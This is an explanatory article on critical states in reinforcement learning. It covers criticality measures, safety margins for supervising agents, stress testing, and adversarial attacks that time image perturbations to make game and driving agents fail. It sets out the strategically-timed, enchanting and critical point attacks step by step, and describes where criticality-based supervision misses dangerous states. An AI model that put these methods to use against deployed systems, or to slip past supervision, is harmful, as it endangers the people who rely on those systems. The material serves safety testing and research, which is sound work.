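# Attacks and Tests Aimed at the States Where a System's Errors Cost Most

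## What makes an error in one state matter more than in another?

An AI system that plays a game, drives a car or carries out computer tasks makes a long series of decisions, and most of them matter little. A car that brakes half a second late does no harm on an empty road, but it may kill someone if there is a stopped lorry ahead. Attackers therefore have reason to wait for the few moments when one mistake does serious damage. Engineers who test a system before release have reason to look for the same moments, because little can go wrong in most situations that arise in ordinary use. Research on both activities draws on the safety testing of aircraft and cars and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

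*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out the field's basic vocabulary. At each time step, the system receives a description of the state, meaning the situation in which it must act, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a given step, up to the end of the episode (one game, say, or one trip). Training aims at a high return, so an action that earns no immediate reward can still be very good or very bad.

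An error can matter more in one state than in another because the system has less time to correct it. In the version of the video game Pong that researchers use, the system plays table tennis against the computer. The reward is +1 when the ball passes the opponent's paddle, −1 when it passes the system's own, and 0 at every other step (Farama Foundation, *Pong*). Suppose the system moves its paddle up when it should have moved down. If the ball is far away, the system has plenty of time to move back, as Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) point out in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, and the return stays the same. If the ball is close, the same wrong move loses the point.

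In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) show that an attack can affect the reward at one moment in a game and not at another. They used a perturbation, which is a change to what the system observes or to its surroundings. In this case, they faintly altered the screen image. At step 25, with the ball far from the paddle, the perturbation had no effect on the reward. At step 84, with the ball about to drop from the top of the screen, it switched the system's move from up to down, and the system missed the ball. Lin and colleagues therefore score an attack by how much it reduces the reward. They argue that the standard for image classifiers, where an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, is wrong for a system that acts over time.

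### Frequency, error probability and cost

Three things determine how much harm a state contributes: how often the system gets into it, how likely the system is to err there, and what an error costs. It is easy to run them together. "Dangerous" can mean any of the three in ordinary speech. If $n(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ in an episode, $e(s)$ the probability of an error on each visit and $c(s)$ the cost of that error, the expected loss is

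$$L = \sum_s n(s)\, e(s)\, c(s).$$

"Stakes" refers to the cost $c(s)$, and a critical state is one where this cost is high. Car makers already separate similar quantities. The consultancy Kugler Maag explains that under the safety standard ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazardous event separately for exposure (how often the situation arises), the severity of possible injuries, and controllability. These ratings match the quantities used here only loosely, since controllability concerns whether someone can still avert the injury.

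An invented example shows how far the three can pull apart. An episode has 1,000 steps, of which ten are critical.

| Steps | Number | Error rate | Cost of an error | Expected errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 990 | 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Critical | 10 | 2% | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.01% | – | 10.1 | 2,009.9 |

The critical steps account for about 2% of the errors and 99.5% of the expected loss. If their error rate doubles to 4%, the average error rate rises only from 1.01% to 1.03%, a change most people would attribute to noise, while the expected loss roughly doubles to 4,009.9. If a new version of the system also makes half as many routine errors, its average error rate is 0.535%, little more than half the original figure. Its expected loss is still about twice the original, so a team that compared the two versions by average error rate would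 release the worse one.

Real systems can be less lopsided than this. Grushin and colleagues trained two systems on Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, and rated each moment with a criticality measure, which estimates the stakes. Most moments scored very low. They then looked at the step just before the system lost the game, over 100 episodes for each system. For one system, 47% of those steps were among the 5% of moments with the highest ratings, and for the other, 22% were. Chance would give 5%. The losses therefore cluster at highly rated moments, but more than half came outside the top 5%, and the experiment does not show how much of this is because the stakes are spread out and how much is because the measure is crude.

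### Why the breakdown is exact

Multiplying three numbers and adding up the products looks like rough bookkeeping, because an error in one state changes which states come next. With careful definitions it is exact. The result that establishes this is the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy and $\pi'$ a reference policy that the tester treats as correct. The gap between their expected returns is

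$$J^{\pi'} - J^{\pi} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s} d_h^{\pi}(s) \sum_{a} \big(\pi'_h(a \mid s) - \pi_h(a \mid s)\big)\, Q_h^{\pi'}(s,a).$$

Here $d_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that the system is in state $s$ at step $h$, $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it then takes action $a$, and $Q_h^{\pi'}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ and following the reference policy ever after. The proof writes each $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. When one adds up the steps, the intermediate values cancel. If the reference policy always takes a single best action $a^*$, the inner sum simplifies to

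$$\sum_{a \neq a^*} \pi_h(a \mid s)\,\big[Q_h^{\pi'}(s,a^*) - Q_h^{\pi'}(s,a)\big],$$

which is the chance of each wrong action times the return that it forfeits. Multiplied by $d_h^{\pi}(s)$, this is the three-part product again.

The frequencies $d_h^{\pi}$ come from the system's own behaviour, including its mistakes. A car whose software lets it drift towards the edge of the lane will be near the edge more often than a car with a careful human driver, so recordings of careful humans give the wrong frequencies for it. The loss from an error is calculated as if the system made no mistakes afterwards. If one mistake leads to another, the loss from the second is counted only in the state where it happens.

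### High stakes and danger are different things

*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the criticality of a state as how much the choice of action there influences the expected return. By this definition, a very dangerous state can have low criticality. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) notes that when a collision is imminent, every action leads to much the same outcome. The critical state comes earlier, while braking would still help. A tester who collects only the last frames before each crash will therefore tend to collect states in which no policy could have done better.

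Spielberg and Azaria (2018), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, give a contrasting case. A car on a straight road without traffic will hit a wall if the driver suddenly wrenches the wheel to one side, even though little seems able to go wrong there. If criticality is judged by the worst available action, nearly every second of driving is critical, and the concept no longer distinguishes some states from others. They suggest giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps based on how the system currently behaves.

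The lemma already multiplies the cost of each wrong action by the probability that the system takes it, so an empty road adds almost nothing to the loss of a system that almost never wrenches the wheel. This weighting is right for accidents but wrong if someone else can make the system wrench the wheel. For an attacker who can do that, the empty road may be as good a target as a busy junction.

### Attacks and stress tests

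An attacker who can cause errors cares little about how often the system errs on its own. In the example above, forcing an error on a routine step adds about 1 to the expected loss, while forcing one on a critical step adds about 9,800 (the system would have erred there 2% of the time anyway). The rarity of critical steps also matters little, as long as they occur and the attacker can recognise them. Lin and colleagues apply this reasoning in their strategically-timed attack, which perturbs only selected steps. Someone testing for natural failures needs all three quantities, because a high-stakes state adds nothing to the expected loss if the system never enters it or never errs in it.

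Attacks and stress tests may use the same perturbations. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes testing as a game against an adversary who chooses disturbances $x$ in the system's environment. The adversary can choose freely, but each disturbance has a likelihood $p(x)$, which engineers estimate from data or expert knowledge. An attacker can ignore $p(x)$ because the disturbance doesn't need to occur naturally. The pixel pattern that beats a Pong player, for example, would practically never arise by accident. Stress testers are looking for rare situations that do occur naturally, so they have to take $p(x)$ into account.

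A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a conference for users of the programming language Julia, described two aircraft on a collision course and a controller that tries to keep them apart. A run of unlucky observation errors can mislead the controller into bad decisions until the aircraft collide. Someone who tampered with the sensors could feed it the same false readings. The exercise is a stress test because ordinary sensor noise sometimes produces such runs, and engineers can work out how often.

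In a formula from Corso and colleagues, the difference between a test and an attack depends on one number, $\lambda$. The search minimises $c(x) - \lambda p(x)$, where $c(x)$ is low when the system comes close to failure, $p(x)$ is the likelihood of $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how much likelihood counts. With a large $\lambda$, the search favours failures that might really happen. With $\lambda = 0$, it ignores likelihood and differs from an attack only in its purpose.

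A successful attack proves that a failure exists and that someone with the right access can trigger it, but it doesn't show how often the system fails in ordinary use. Likewise, a low failure rate in ordinary use gives little assurance against an opponent who can choose when to attack.

### Finding a failure and measuring the risk

Testers also differ in what they want to know. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Let $f(x)$ be the course of events that follows from the disturbances $x$, and let $\psi$ be the safety property, for example "the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time". Falsification looks for any $x$ for which $f(x)$ violates $\psi$. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the violation with the highest $p(x)$. Failure probability estimation computes

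$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\big],$$

the share of all runs, weighted by how likely they are, that end in a violation. Falsification and most-likely failure analysis are both failure search, since each ends with a concrete case that an engineer can study and repair. Computing $P_{\text{fail}}$ is risk estimation, and it yields the failure rate if $p(x)$ matches the conditions of use.

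Finding a single failure does not establish how often a system fails, since the rate could be one in ten or one in a billion. Searching for longer does not necessarily help. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the probability from the start, because the process also finds failures and makes it easy to pick out the most likely one. This is attractive when a tester has the resources for it. A regulator deciding whether to approve an aircraft needs the failure rate, though a developer who only wants the next bug to fix may not.

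$P_{\text{fail}}$ also treats all violations alike, so how much harm a violation does affects it only through the choice of $\psi$. In the earlier 1,000-step example, if errors at different steps are independent, the same system fails in 99.996% of episodes when any error counts as a failure, but in 18% when only an error on a critical step counts.

### Average, tail and worst case

Testers who record losses instead of counting failures still have to decide how to summarise those losses. In the same example, four reasonable summaries differ by a factor of about ten thousand.

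| Summary of the loss per episode | Value |
|---|---|
| Typical episode (median) | about 10 |
| Mean | about 2,010 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of episodes | about 11,700 |
| Worst possible episode | 100,990 |

The mean of the worst 10% is a tail measure called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) writes it as $\text{CVaR}_{0.9}$, the expected loss on the hardest 10% of tasks. *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the opposite convention, in which the parameter is the share of cases included in the mean. At 1, the measure is the ordinary mean, and as the parameter shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst case.

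Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research should look at the tail, because when losses have a long tail, an excellent average can conceal rare, severe failures. The argument is sound, but "average" can mean two different numbers. The average error rate, 1.01%, gives every step equal weight and misses nearly everything that matters. The mean loss, 2,010, weights each error by the loss it causes, so it rises with the critical error rate. The loss in the worst possible episode is 100,990 whether the system errs on 2% of critical steps or 0.002%, so it is useless for comparing the two. A worst case is more informative when it is limited, for example to the most damage an attacker can do by forcing one error, which here is 10,000.

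A short test can give a poor estimate of the mean loss because it can miss the events that account for almost all of it. There is a 36% chance that no critical error occurs in five episodes, and the tester would then estimate the mean loss at about 10.

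## How can the critical states be identified?

A tester with a simulator can directly measure how much the choice of action matters in a state by saving the state, trying each available action, playing each version through to the end and comparing the returns. This is too slow to do for every state, since one Atari game can run to thousands of steps, and it is impossible for a car on a real road, which can't be reset to an earlier state. Researchers have therefore looked for numbers that are quick to compute and that rise when the choice of action matters more. Most of these criticality measures use values that the system already computes to choose its next action.

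### Measures taken from the system's own preferences

To time their attacks, Lin and colleagues take the gap between the probabilities of the system's most and least preferred actions:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s).$$

For a well-trained Pong player, the gap is close to 0 while the ball is far away and approaches 1 when the ball is about to arrive, because the player then puts nearly all its probability on one move. Some systems estimate action values instead of action probabilities. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. For these systems, Lin and colleagues first convert the values into probabilities with the softmax formula, $e^{Q(s,a)/T} / \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}$, where a higher temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even.

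Grushin and colleagues subtract the lowest action value from the highest, $\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, without converting the values to probabilities. The result has the same units as the return, so a gap of 5 means that the worst action is five points worse than the best, by the system's own estimate. A probability gap of 0.9 doesn't show how many points are at stake. However, one terrible action is enough to make a state look critical, as with the wrenched steering wheel. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the "lazy gap" as a point of comparison, which reduces this problem by subtracting the average value instead of the lowest.

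Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, start from uncertainty. A state is important, on their definition, if choosing an action there removes much of the variance in the return $G$:

$$SI(s) = \mathrm{Var}[G \mid s] - \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s,a]\big] = \mathrm{Var}_a\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

The second step uses the law of total variance to split the variance of the return into a part due to the choice of action and a part that remains once the action is known. Karino and colleagues weight all actions equally and call the top 10% of states critical. In their maze of 121 cells, which had a line of cliffs down the middle with a single gap, state importance peaked in the gap. In the Atari game Breakout, importance was high while the paddle still had to reach the ball and dropped once the paddle was in place,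 because by then any move would return the ball.

However, ranking states by variance can put them in the wrong order. Grushin and colleagues imagine a state with 21 possible actions, where the policy's choice earns 100 and the other twenty each earn −100. A random action earns about 190 less than the policy's choice on average, and the variance is about 1,814. If the 21 actions instead earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, a random action earns only 100 less than the best one on average, but the variance is higher, at about 3,667.

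All these measures treat a strong preference as a sign of high stakes. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, use hesitation instead. They study language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web, and define a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent redraws one action from its own policy. In over half of 294 states from 70 tasks, the choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome, while in about 10% the standard deviation was above 0.4. (A reward that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5.) Redrawing actions takes a lot of computation, so they use entropy as a substitute, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. The substitute is rough, since their effect size implies that a high-criticality state has higher entropy than a low-criticality one in about 71% of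 random pairs. *DiVeR* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots and treats a state as more critical the more a policy's sampled actions differ from one another.

### Measures learned from whole episodes

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model on finished episodes to predict the final reward from the sequence of states and actions, without using probabilities or action values. The last stage of the model is a weighted sum over time steps, and the weights serve as importance scores. EDGE therefore finds steps that predict the result, which may not be the steps that caused it. In a lost game of Pong, it highlighted the last few steps, in which the player missed the ball, though the useful decision may have come earlier.

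StateMask intervenes instead of predicting. Cheng and colleagues train a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether to leave the system alone or replace its action with a random one. If $\eta$ is the expected total reward, the training minimises

$$|\eta(\text{masked system}) - \eta(\text{original system})|$$

while encouraging the mask to randomise as often as it can. The states where the mask leaves the system alone are the critical ones. To compare methods, Cheng and colleagues interfered with the 10% of steps that each one rated highest. In Pong, the system's win rate fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask, 63 with EDGE and 36 with the lazy gap. The differences were smaller elsewhere: in the board game Connect 4, the falls were 35, 33 and 23 points.

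Using the same scores to repair the system helped much less. Cheng and colleagues retrained each system from the steps that StateMask flagged, and win rates rose by 1.9 points in Pong and at most 2.4 in the other games they list. This is partly because a Pong player that can lose 85 points of its win rate has at most 15 left to gain. The contrast would also be expected if the flagged steps are mostly ones where the system already plays well and has a lot to lose.

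### True criticality and safety margins

None of this establishes how often a measure is wrong about a particular state. To find out, Grushin and colleagues define a quantity that the quick measures ought to track. True criticality is the expected drop in return when random actions replace the system's own for $n$ steps in a row, starting at step $t$:

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma].$$

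Here $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with those $n$ actions randomised, and $R_\gamma$ is the discounted return, in which rewards count for slightly less with each step into the future. A random action may be the one the system would have chosen anyway.

Repeated simulation can estimate how much the return drops, on average, when $n$ random actions replace the system's own at step $t$. The program saves the game at step $t$, lets the system play on and records the return. It then goes back to the saved position, plays $n$ random actions, hands control back to the system and records the return again. It repeats this at least ten times, and continues until the average drop is accurate to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than 459 steps ahead are weighted at less than 1%, so each trial can stop there.

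Collecting the data took about a week on one desktop machine, so the method is too slow for live use. Grushin and colleagues therefore use a faster proxy, calibrated against true criticality. The proxy is the gap between the highest and lowest action values for systems trained with APE-X, and between the highest and lowest log probabilities for systems trained with A3C. They took one moment from each of 1,000 episodes, half of them at random and half chosen to cover the range of proxy values, and computed true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. This gives a distribution of true criticality for any proxy value $p$ and number of random actions $n$. The loss should exceed the distribution's 95th percentile, $b_{0.95}(p,n)$, only one time in twenty.

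The safety margin turns this into a number of mistakes. Given a limit $\zeta$ on the acceptable loss, it is

$$s(p,\zeta) = \max\{\,n : b_{0.95}(p,n') \le \zeta \ \text{ for all } n' \le n\,\}.$$

A margin of 4 means that four random actions in a row will probably cause a loss of no more than $\zeta$. While the system runs, its operator only has to look up the current proxy value in a table.

Grushin and colleagues tested two systems on Pong and two on Beamrider. The proxy was noisy. For the A3C Pong player, it understated the importance of moments in the middle of its range. The APE-X Pong player sometimes lost more after 16 random actions than after 32, apparently because the shorter disturbance disrupted its play for longer. The margins remained fairly reliable because a noisy proxy raises the 95th percentile, which makes the margin more conservative. On 200 moments held back from the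 calibration, the bound held 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the game, the system and $n$.

In Beamrider, the margins also shrank before the system's ship was destroyed. With $\zeta = 1$, the A3C system's margin averaged 9.2 over a whole game and 2.5 one step before the end. For the APE-X system, the figures were 4.7 and 2.0. The earlier figure of 47% came from the A3C system. Grushin and colleagues present it as the share of losses in the lowest 5% of safety margins, and add that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent about half of the system's errors.

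### Would supervision have prevented the losses?

The experiment cannot support that, because it involved no human supervision. The 47% also counts only the last step before each loss. In an Atari game, that step comes a fraction of a second before the end, too late for a person to react and perhaps too late for any move to prevent the loss. The APE-X system gave little earlier warning. Four steps before the end, its margin was 4.5, close to its average of 4.7. The A3C system gave more warning, with a margin of 3.4 at that point against an average of 9.2.

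False alarms are another problem. Flagging 5% of the steps in a 2,000-step game marks 100 steps, and only one of them can be the last before the loss. A supervisor would also need to know a better action, but the proxy only indicates that the system rates its options very differently.

A fair test would compare intervening at the flagged steps with intervening in the same way at randomly chosen steps. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, did this with a language model acting in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. Zhang took 30 failed episodes and chose one of four positions in each, for instance the one where the model had been least confident. At that position, the model took whichever alternative action had succeeded most often in trial runs. Success was 8.5 percentage points higher than when the model repeated its original action, but only 3.3 points higher than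 when the same procedure started from a random position, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. The better actions helped, but the experiment was too small to show that choosing positions by score was better than choosing them at random. The A3C result in Beamrider has no comparison with random steps.

### Where the measures go wrong

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry. Braking has a return of 0 and driving on has a return of −100. The stakes are 100 under any policy, but the measures give very different results for three policies.

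| Policy | Chance of braking | Preference gap | True criticality, $n=1$ | Standard deviation over own actions | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 99% | 0.98 | 49 | 10 | 1 |
| Indifferent | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Confidently wrong | 1% | 0.98 | −49 | 10 | 99 |

An alarm based on the preference gap would sound for both the good policy and the confidently wrong one, because their gaps are the same. The wrong policy's true criticality is negative because random driving would be an improvement. Grushin and colleagues recognise that true criticality is low when the system's own bad move destroys the ship. They rely on the proxy staying high, because the network has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. Measuring the drop from an optimal policy would solve the problem in principle, but they reject this as impractical because someone would first have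 to find that policy.

Both measures do worse on the indifferent policy. It has not learned that the lorry matters, so its preference gap is 0, and replacing its coin-flip with another coin-flip changes nothing. Shen and colleagues' measure works well here, but it gives both confident policies a low score. Exact action values would identify the critical state in every row, because the best value minus the worst is always 100. However, the available values are estimates, usually from the same network that made the mistake.

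The last column shows the headroom, which is how much better the best action is than the policy's average choice. *Critical-State RL* (2026) includes headroom, measured against a reference policy, in its definition of a critical state. It also requires the values of the policy's own actions to vary, which would exclude a driver that never brakes. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise calls a state critical if changing the policy there would produce a large gain, so a flaw in the policy makes additional states critical. Headroom is the right quantity for deciding what to repair. In the example it equals the chance of an error times the resulting loss, so it measures expected loss rather than stakes. It therefore gives almost no weight to the good driver's encounter with the lorry, which an attacker would want to know about.

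Damage that builds up over many steps is hard to detect with any single-step measure. If a car drifts one centimetre to the left at every step, no single error matters as long as the car steers back afterwards. Randomising 32 steps in a row only partly addresses this, because random errors largely cancel out. If each error is one centimetre left or right, the car typically ends up about 6 centimetres off course, whereas a steady drift takes it 32 centimetres off. StateMask has some advantage because its mask randomises many steps of the same episode during training, so the reward reflects their combined damage.

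Random errors are also a poor guide to the harm an attacker could do by choosing the worst action. Suppose there are six actions and only one sequence of four causes a crash, with a loss of 100. Four random actions produce that sequence once in 1,296 tries, for an expected loss of 0.08. If the limit on expected loss is 1, the safety margin is at least four random actions, but an attacker can cause the crash in exactly four steps. Grushin and colleagues chose random actions because the only "worst action" available to them was the one the policy ranks last, and a flawed policy may be wrong about that too.

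Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, get round this by training an adversary to find the worst small error. They work with robot arms that learn by copying human demonstrations. If $\bar Q$ is higher when failure is more likely and $\pi_E(s)$ is the demonstrator's action, their measure is

$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \bar Q(s, \pi_E(s)+\delta) - \bar Q(s, \pi_E(s)),$$

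where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the error $\delta$. In a task where the arm picks up a hammer, this peaked just before the grasp, when the gripper was lining up with the handle. The variance of action values and the gap between best and average both missed that phase and peaked during contact. Those two measures consider every possible action, including wild ones, while a robot that copies people tends to be slightly off.

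Ciftci and colleagues then retrained the robots with more weight on the states that each measure rated highly. Average success over four simulated tasks was 48.5% before retraining and 61.5% after retraining with their measure, compared with 49.2% with the variance and 46.0% with the gap. One task, inserting a peg, showed no gain, but the original policy was already accurate at its critical states. The measure is limited as a guide to attacks because it depends on the chosen $\epsilon$ and because its adversary keeps interfering at later steps, so a state may score low only because the adversary would ruin the task later anyway.

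### Critical states that a measure misses

The usual way to evaluate a criticality measure is to disturb the system at the steps it rates highest and see how much the reward falls. Guo and colleagues do a version of this when they randomise the longest unbroken run of top-rated steps. Such a test penalises false positives, because disturbing a harmless step uses up part of the disturbance budget, but it barely penalises false negatives. Suppose an episode has 40 equally critical steps, and one measure rates all of them highest while another rates 20 of them highest and the rest as harmless. A test that disturbs the top 20 steps gives both measures the same score. The second measure is as useful as the first to an attacker, who needs only a few critical steps, but it is dangerous for someone deciding which steps can go without supervision.

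Cheng and colleagues also checked whether StateMask had missed critical states. They randomised the steps that the mask marked as unimportant and compared the total reward with the original. If the mask had missed many critical states, the reward should have dropped. Over ten games it changed by 5% on average and by 15% at most. This is useful evidence, but a rare disaster barely changes an average. They also point out that StateMask may miss states whose good and bad effects on the reward cancel out within an episode.

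Grushin and colleagues look for misses directly by computing true criticality at both low-rated and high-rated moments. But their bound allows one moment in twenty to be worse than the table indicates. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step episode, only 1% of the steps are critical, so a bound that holds for 95% of moments could be wrong about every critical step. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), a two-page account of the same work, suggests that users worried about this could lower the allowance to 1%, but checking a stricter bound takes more data. If a type of critical state occurs at one moment in 1,000, a random sample of 500 moments has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it.

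## How do attackers choose the few moments to perturb?

An attacker who can interfere only a few times has to plan, because an attack used now is not available later, and each one that works changes the states that follow. Lin and colleagues wrote this down as an optimisation problem in 2017. An episode has $L$ steps. At each step $t$, the attacker decides whether to interfere ($b_t = 1$) or not ($b_t = 0$) and picks a perturbation $\delta_t$ to add to the observation $s_t$. The aim is to make the victim's expected return as low as possible with at most $\Gamma$ perturbed steps:

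$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t\Big] \quad\text{where}\quad \bar s_t = s_t + b_t\,\delta_t,\quad b_t \in \{0,1\},\quad \sum_{t} b_t \le \Gamma.$$

Here $\bar s_t$ is the observation the victim receives. The size of each perturbation has its own limit, usually written $\epsilon$. Papers on these attacks use "budget" for both this limit and the limit on the number of perturbed steps, so an attack with a very small budget may still perturb every step slightly.

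Trying every option is impractical. Each step can be attacked or left alone, so an episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible timings. For 1,000 steps, that number has 302 digits. Allowing at most five attacks reduces it to about 8.3 trillion, but the attacker still has to choose the perturbations for each timing. Fixing the timing in advance would also work poorly, because the best moment to attack depends on how the episode unfolds.

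Dynamic programming avoids the list of timings by working backwards from the last step. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) does this for several attackers and victims, and treats the unspent budget as part of the state. With one attacker and $b$ attacks left, the lowest return the attacker can force from state $s$ is

$$W_t(s,b) = \min\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r_t + W_{t+1}(s',b) \mid \pi(s)\big],\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}\big[r_t + W_{t+1}(s',b-1) \mid \pi(s+\delta)\big]\Big\}.$$

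The first term is the result of waiting, and the second is the result of attacking. The computation now grows in proportion to $L$ instead of exponentially, but it also grows with the number of states, which makes it practical for a small grid but impossible for a game whose states are images. The attacker would also need to know exactly how the environment responds to each action.

Even when the recursion can't be solved, it helps explain when to attack. An attack is worthwhile when the damage it would do now exceeds what it would be worth later, so the threshold should depend on how many attacks and how much time remain. Suppose the attacker has one attack left, and using it at any given opportunity would take between 0 and 1 point from the victim, with all values equally likely. With one more opportunity to come, the attacker should strike for any loss above 0.5. With ten more to come,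 the threshold rises to about 0.86. *Learning to Attack* (2026) uses a threshold of this type against bandit systems, which repeatedly choose among options and learn from the response. The attacker skips low-value moments and may finish with part of the budget unused. The first attacks on game-playing systems were much cruder.

### From every frame to selected frames

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, did not choose moments at all. They perturbed every step, which Lin and colleagues later named the uniform attack. To compute each perturbation, they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a cheap technique from research on image classifiers:

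$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

$J$ is a loss that rises as the network with weights $\theta$ moves away from its preferred action $y$ on image $x$. The gradient gives the direction of change in each pixel that raises the loss, and the method shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. Huang and colleagues tested this on four Atari games and three training algorithms. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more.

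That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered picture in that format turns it back into the original. The attacker therefore has to change the network's numerical input after the software has converted the image. Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on a different network trained for the same game. These did less damage but still lowered the score considerably in most games, so the attacker does not always need the victim network's weights.

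In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) tested whether fewer perturbations would be enough. They attacked one Pong player in three ways, with $\epsilon = 0.001$. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per game, was not very effective. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine in between worked as well as computing one for every frame. This saves computation but still alters every frame. The third attack perturbed a frame only when the network's value estimate, its prediction of the return from the current state onwards, was above 1.4. This took about 120 perturbations per game and did much more damage than a similar number at fixed intervals.

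The comparison is convincing evidence that timing matters, at least in Pong, because the number and size of the perturbations were nearly the same. But value is only a rough guide to how much the next action matters. It is also high when a Pong player will win the point whatever it does next. Kos and Song chose moments of high value to disrupt the player just before it scored, so their method would overlook moments when the player had to make a difficult save.

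Lin and colleagues' strategically-timed attack comes closer to measuring stakes. It perturbs a step when the preference gap between the most and least preferred actions reaches a threshold $\beta$. The attacker searches for a small change to the image, at most 0.007 per pixel, that makes the least preferred action the most preferred one. In tests on Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command, perturbing 25% of the steps reduced the reward, on average, as much as perturbing all of them.

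This is a large reduction, but a quarter of an episode is still more than a few moments. The method also doesn't enforce the cap $\Gamma$ from the formal problem, since the attacker sets $\beta$ and only finds out afterwards how many steps were attacked. Because $\beta$ is fixed, the attacker can't adjust its standard to the number of attacks it has left.

### Planning a route to a bad state

Some disasters happen only after a series of wrong actions, none of which does much harm alone. Lin and colleagues designed the enchanting attack for this case. The attacker picks a target state and tries to steer the victim there in $H$ steps.

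1. Train a model that predicts future video frames from the current frame and a series of actions.
2. Sample 2,000 action sequences of length $H$ and predict where each would lead.
3. Keep the 400 that end closest to the target, sample new sequences that resemble them, and repeat.
4. Perturb the current image so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe the real result and plan again from there.

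Replanning after each step lets the attacker recover when a perturbation fails or a prediction is wrong. For targets fewer than 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted less accurately.

Lin and colleagues generated the targets in this experiment by playing random actions from a saved position and recording where the game ended up, so the targets were not disasters. The 70% therefore measures how well an attacker can steer the victim to a state that random play can reach. Steering it into a crash may be harder, particularly if that takes an unusual series of moves. The enchanting attack also perturbs every step on the way to the target, so the attacker does not have to choose which moments to perturb.

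### Predicting the damage and learning when to strike

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the preference gap considers only the current step. Their critical point attack looks ahead. The attacker first trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker uses it to predict where the victim will be $M$ steps later if left alone, then repeats the prediction for every possible sequence of $N$ forced actions. A function $T$, written by hand for each task, scores how dangerous a state is. The attacker strikes if some sequence satisfies

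$$|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})| > \Delta,$$

where $s'_{t+M}$ is the predicted state under attack and $\Delta$ is a threshold.

In the driving game TORCS, $T$ was the car's distance from the centre of the road. At each step, Sun and colleagues compared the predicted effects of 200 steering angles three steps ahead. Perturbing a single step usually caused a collision or loss of control, and the predictions identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. In Pong and Breakout, $T$ combined the distance between ball and paddle with the probability that the ball would get past. Perturbing two consecutive steps made the paddle miss.

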